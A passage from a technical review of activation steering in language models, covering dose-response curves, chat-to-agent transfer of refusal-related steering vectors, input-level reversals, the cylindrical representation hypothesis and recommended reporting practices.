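A single ratio can't distinguish a change in potency from a change in the maximum. If the second setting had the same EC50 of 5 but a maximum of 0.9, the ratio at dose 9 would also be 0.90. At dose 3, however, the ratio is 0.63 for the shifted curve and would still be 0.90 for the curve with the lower maximum.

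### The same vector in a chat and in an agent

Lucas Pinto studied this problem in real models in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*. Researchers usually calibrate steering vectors on single chat messages, but developers may use the model as an agent that plans, calls tools and reads the results. Pinto gave each model the same 200 tasks as chat messages and as agent tasks, with dummy tools that returned fixed answers. Some of the vectors increased refusals and others reduced them. Pinto measured the share of coherent outputs that were refusals at each dose, then fitted an S-curve for each setting.

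Pinto tested eight combinations of model and vector, across six models, and looked for a ceiling in each. The ceiling is the dose at which the gap between chat and agent has passed its peak and is no longer larger for the real vector than for random vectors of the same length. Pinto accepted six combinations. In three of them, both midpoints were below the ceiling. In the other three, the tested doses never reached a ceiling, so the midpoints could not be checked against one. The table shows the four accepted combinations in which steering increased refusals. Of these, only Llama-3.1-8B had a ceiling within the tested doses. The last column divides the effect in the agent by the effect in the chat at the same dose.

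| Model | EC50 in chat | EC50 in agent | Agent ÷ chat | Effect ratio, low to high doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 | 0.07 to 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 | 10.05 to 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 | 2.01 to 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 | |

Pinto calculated effect ratios for five combinations, before adding Gemma-3-12B. In all five, the ratio crossed 1, so the vector seemed weaker in the agent at some doses and stronger at others. Llama's ratio was 1.00 at one dose, and Qwen2.5-7B's was 1.04 at another. Someone who measured only those doses would conclude that both vectors transfer almost perfectly, yet Llama needed a higher dose in the agent and Qwen2.5-7B a much lower one. The ratio also depended on how Pinto calculated it from the same data. Llama's was 0.97 when Pinto compared the areas under the two curves and 1.11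 at the highest dose, and neither confidence interval included 1.

The worked example shows that a shifted midpoint alone can't make the ratio cross 1, so these curves must also differ in some other way. Their fitted upper levels were almost equal, but their starting levels could differ. For example, if both curves end at 1 but one starts at 0.1 and the other at 0.2, the gains at high doses are 0.9 and 0.8, a ratio of 1.13.

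Differences in activation length don't explain the shifts in EC50. In the five combinations that Pinto checked, activations were 9% to 14% shorter in the agent than in chat. This makes the same α relatively stronger in the agent and should lower every EC50, but Llama's rose. Expressing Llama's doses relative to activation length widens the gap between agent and chat from 21% to 36%.

Pinto excluded OLMo-2-7B's refusal-increasing vector, which had the largest apparent shift towards higher doses. In the agent, its effect reached 0.995 at a dose of 30 and fell to about zero at 43. Only 23% of the outputs were coherent at 30, and only two outputs were coherent at 43. The fitting program fitted an inverted S-curve to the drop, with a midpoint at 37, which gave a shift of +20.4. Using the doses at which the measured effects first crossed one half gave a shift of −3.6. Pinto treats neither number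 as a valid estimate.

The evidence for shifts in both directions is weaker than the evidence against the ratio. Of the five shifts whose confidence intervals excluded zero, only Llama's was positive, and its interval included zero when Pinto dropped the doses at or above the ceiling. The admission rules also made positive shifts harder to observe, so the study can't show how common they are. The chat prompt contained an instruction about complying that the agent prompt lacked, so the prompts differed in more than format.

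The size of a shift also varied by a factor of up to three with the fitted function, but its direction rarely changed. In three of five combinations, the shift differed between the lower and upper parts of the curve. An EC50 ratio of 0.63 therefore describes the shift at the midpoint and may not hold elsewhere.

Pinto also tried to predict the shifts from measurements taken before the model generated any text. The predictor ranked the first four cases correctly, which would happen by chance one time in 24. It then forecast that Gemma-3-12B would need a higher dose in the agent, but the EC50 was 38% lower. For now, finding the right dose for a new setting requires measuring the dose-response curve in that setting.

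### Inputs that respond in reverse

All these summaries describe an average over inputs. If a vector adds 2 to the logit difference on two thirds of inputs and subtracts 1 on the rest, the average change is +1, although the logit difference does not rise by 1 on any input.

Joschka Braun found a similar mixture in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which uses Tan and colleagues' slope to rank 36 datasets by how well steering works. Braun steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 500 test questions from each dataset. Steering raised the logit difference on average but lowered it on about a third of the inputs, and that share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. These shares count a drop of 0.01 the same as a drop of 3 and come from a single steering strength, so they don't show how large the drops are or whether another strength would remove them.

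Each pair of positive and negative training examples gives an activation difference, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Reversals were more common when the differences varied more in direction. In the most steerable datasets, the individual differences were on average about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable, more than four times as long. Because the components at right angles to the steering vector cancel in the average, these ratios imply length-weighted mean cosines with the steering vector of about 0.5 and less than 0.25, respectively. Reversals were also more common in datasets whose positive and negative examples overlapped along the steering direction. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), a version of Bas and Novak's study of 50 behaviours, found no such link, but it scored written answers instead of logits.

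Predictors like these rank datasets but don't identify which inputs will reverse. Tan and colleagues found that the format of the questions was one cause. Although they had balanced answer positions when building the vectors, steering often worked better when the desired answer had a particular label, "A" in some datasets and "B" in others. This preference explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. Shih and colleagues saw a related effect when they changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but part of the steering effect stayed with the old ones.

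*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that a steering vector can strengthen whichever answer is already more probable. In Gemma-3-4B, a vector built to favour correct answers worked when the correct answer was initially more probable, but favoured the wrong answer when the wrong answer was initially more probable. If this holds more widely, researchers could predict many reversals in a vector's effect from the unsteered probabilities.

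Other inputs need stronger steering but don't reverse. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts hardly responded at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 almost always changed their logits, but the text often became incoherent or drifted off topic.

Differences in sensitivity can also make the EC50 of the average curve unrepresentative of any input. Suppose half of the inputs have an EC50 of 2 and half have an EC50 of 10, with n = 3 for all of them. The average curve reaches half of its maximum at a dose of about 4.5, where the sensitive inputs are at 92% of their maximum and the others are at 8%.

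### The cylindrical hypothesis

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that some of this variation cannot be predicted from the vectors. Like the linear representation hypothesis, their theory gives each concept a fixed direction. But it drops the further assumption that the directions of unrelated concepts are at right angles, because a model may have more concepts than dimensions.

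For a given input, the axis of the cylinder is an arrow from the current representation to one that would produce fluent text expressing the target concept. The arrow is the sum of contributions from many concepts, whose parts at right angles to the axis cancel out. A steering vector built from many examples will usually point slightly away from any one input's axis. Its sideways part mixes the target concept with others. If the target's share is larger than the combined share of the rest, the sideways part helps the concept appear. Otherwise, it delays or suppresses the concept. The theory represents these sideways directions as a plane divided into sensitive and insensitive sectors.

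The sectors depend on the mix of concepts behind the axis, and different mixes can produce the same axis. For example, suppose three concepts in two dimensions have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (0.6, 0.8) could be one unit of the third concept, or 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second. Gao and colleagues use this ambiguity to prove that the axis and the steering vector together don't determine whether an input is in a sensitive sector.

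The theory's predictions were tested on 100 concepts, using Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat. When the sideways part of the steering vector was shrunk, the concept appeared only at higher strengths and the text stayed coherent for longer. But this also shortens the whole vector, so almost any theory would predict a weaker effect and less damage. In another test, pairs of inputs with similar axes were no more likely than others to need similar strengths for the concept to appear, with a correlation of −0.034. This fits the theory, although noise in judging when a concept first appears could also hide a relationship.

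The proof rules out reliable prediction only when it is based on those two vectors alone. The unsteered answer probabilities provide more information, so the proof and the answer-basin account could both be right. Gao and colleagues expect averages over many inputs to remain measurable. Their own score is the slope of the success rate against steering strength, divided by the vector's length.

### A reporting procedure

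Researchers should report the dose as a relative strength, together with the layer and the tokens they steered. Wu and colleagues found that, with raw coefficients, steering appeared to become steadily more effective as Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the length of the unscaled vector ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, depending on the model. When they used relative strength and chose the layer and dose on separate concepts, the effect had no clear trend with size. A moderate increase remained possible, because the 95% confidence interval for the change per doubling in size ran from −0.11 to +0.73. Relative strength doesn't make all doses equivalent. In Pinto's data, it reduced the spread of chat midpoints across models from 479-fold to 22-fold.

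The doses should fall on both sides of the midpoint in every setting. Pinto requires at least five doses, with the highest at least four times the lowest. Of 25 pairs of chat and agent curves in an earlier dataset, only one met this standard. A small pilot can show where the response rises, so that most of the doses can be placed there. In the worked example, doses of 3, 4.5, 6, 9 and 15 would cover effects from 0.18 to 0.96 in one setting and from 0.11 to 0.94 in the other. An unsteered run gives the starting level.

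At each dose, researchers should also add random vectors of the same length to the same inputs. Pinto used at least five random vectors per combination. Wu and colleagues add a stricter test to check that the effect is specific to the concept. A vector for a competing concept, such as Tokyo instead of Paris, must move the result in the opposite direction.

Coherence should be plotted as a separate curve over the same doses, with the number of outputs behind each point. Judging only the coherent outputs keeps broken text out of the measured effect, but it can leave almost nothing to judge, as in the OLMo case. It is also useful to compare the dose that produces half of the maximum effect (the EC50) with the dose at which coherence has fallen by half. If coherence halves at a lower dose than the fitted EC50, the EC50 mostly describes damaged text.

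A report can show how much effects vary between inputs by giving the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the individual effects at each dose, along with the share of effects that reverse by more than a stated amount. For multiple-choice tests, it should give separate results for each position of the desired answer. Comparisons between settings should use the same inputs and report both starting levels, both maxima, and the ratio of EC50s with its confidence interval. Refitting with a second S-shaped function shows how much the ratio depends on the choice of function. If the response reverses direction or never levels off as the dose increases, the measured points are a better summary than an EC50.

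The last item is a working range, which consists of a relation, the interval of doses over which it holds, and its error. For the curve with an EC50 of 5, the effect stays within 0.02 of the straight line 0.152d − 0.278 between doses of 3 and 6. The response is linear there but not proportional to dose, since doubling the dose from 3 to 6 multiplies the effect by 3.6. At a dose of 9, the true effect is 0.85, but the line gives 1.09, which is above the maximum.
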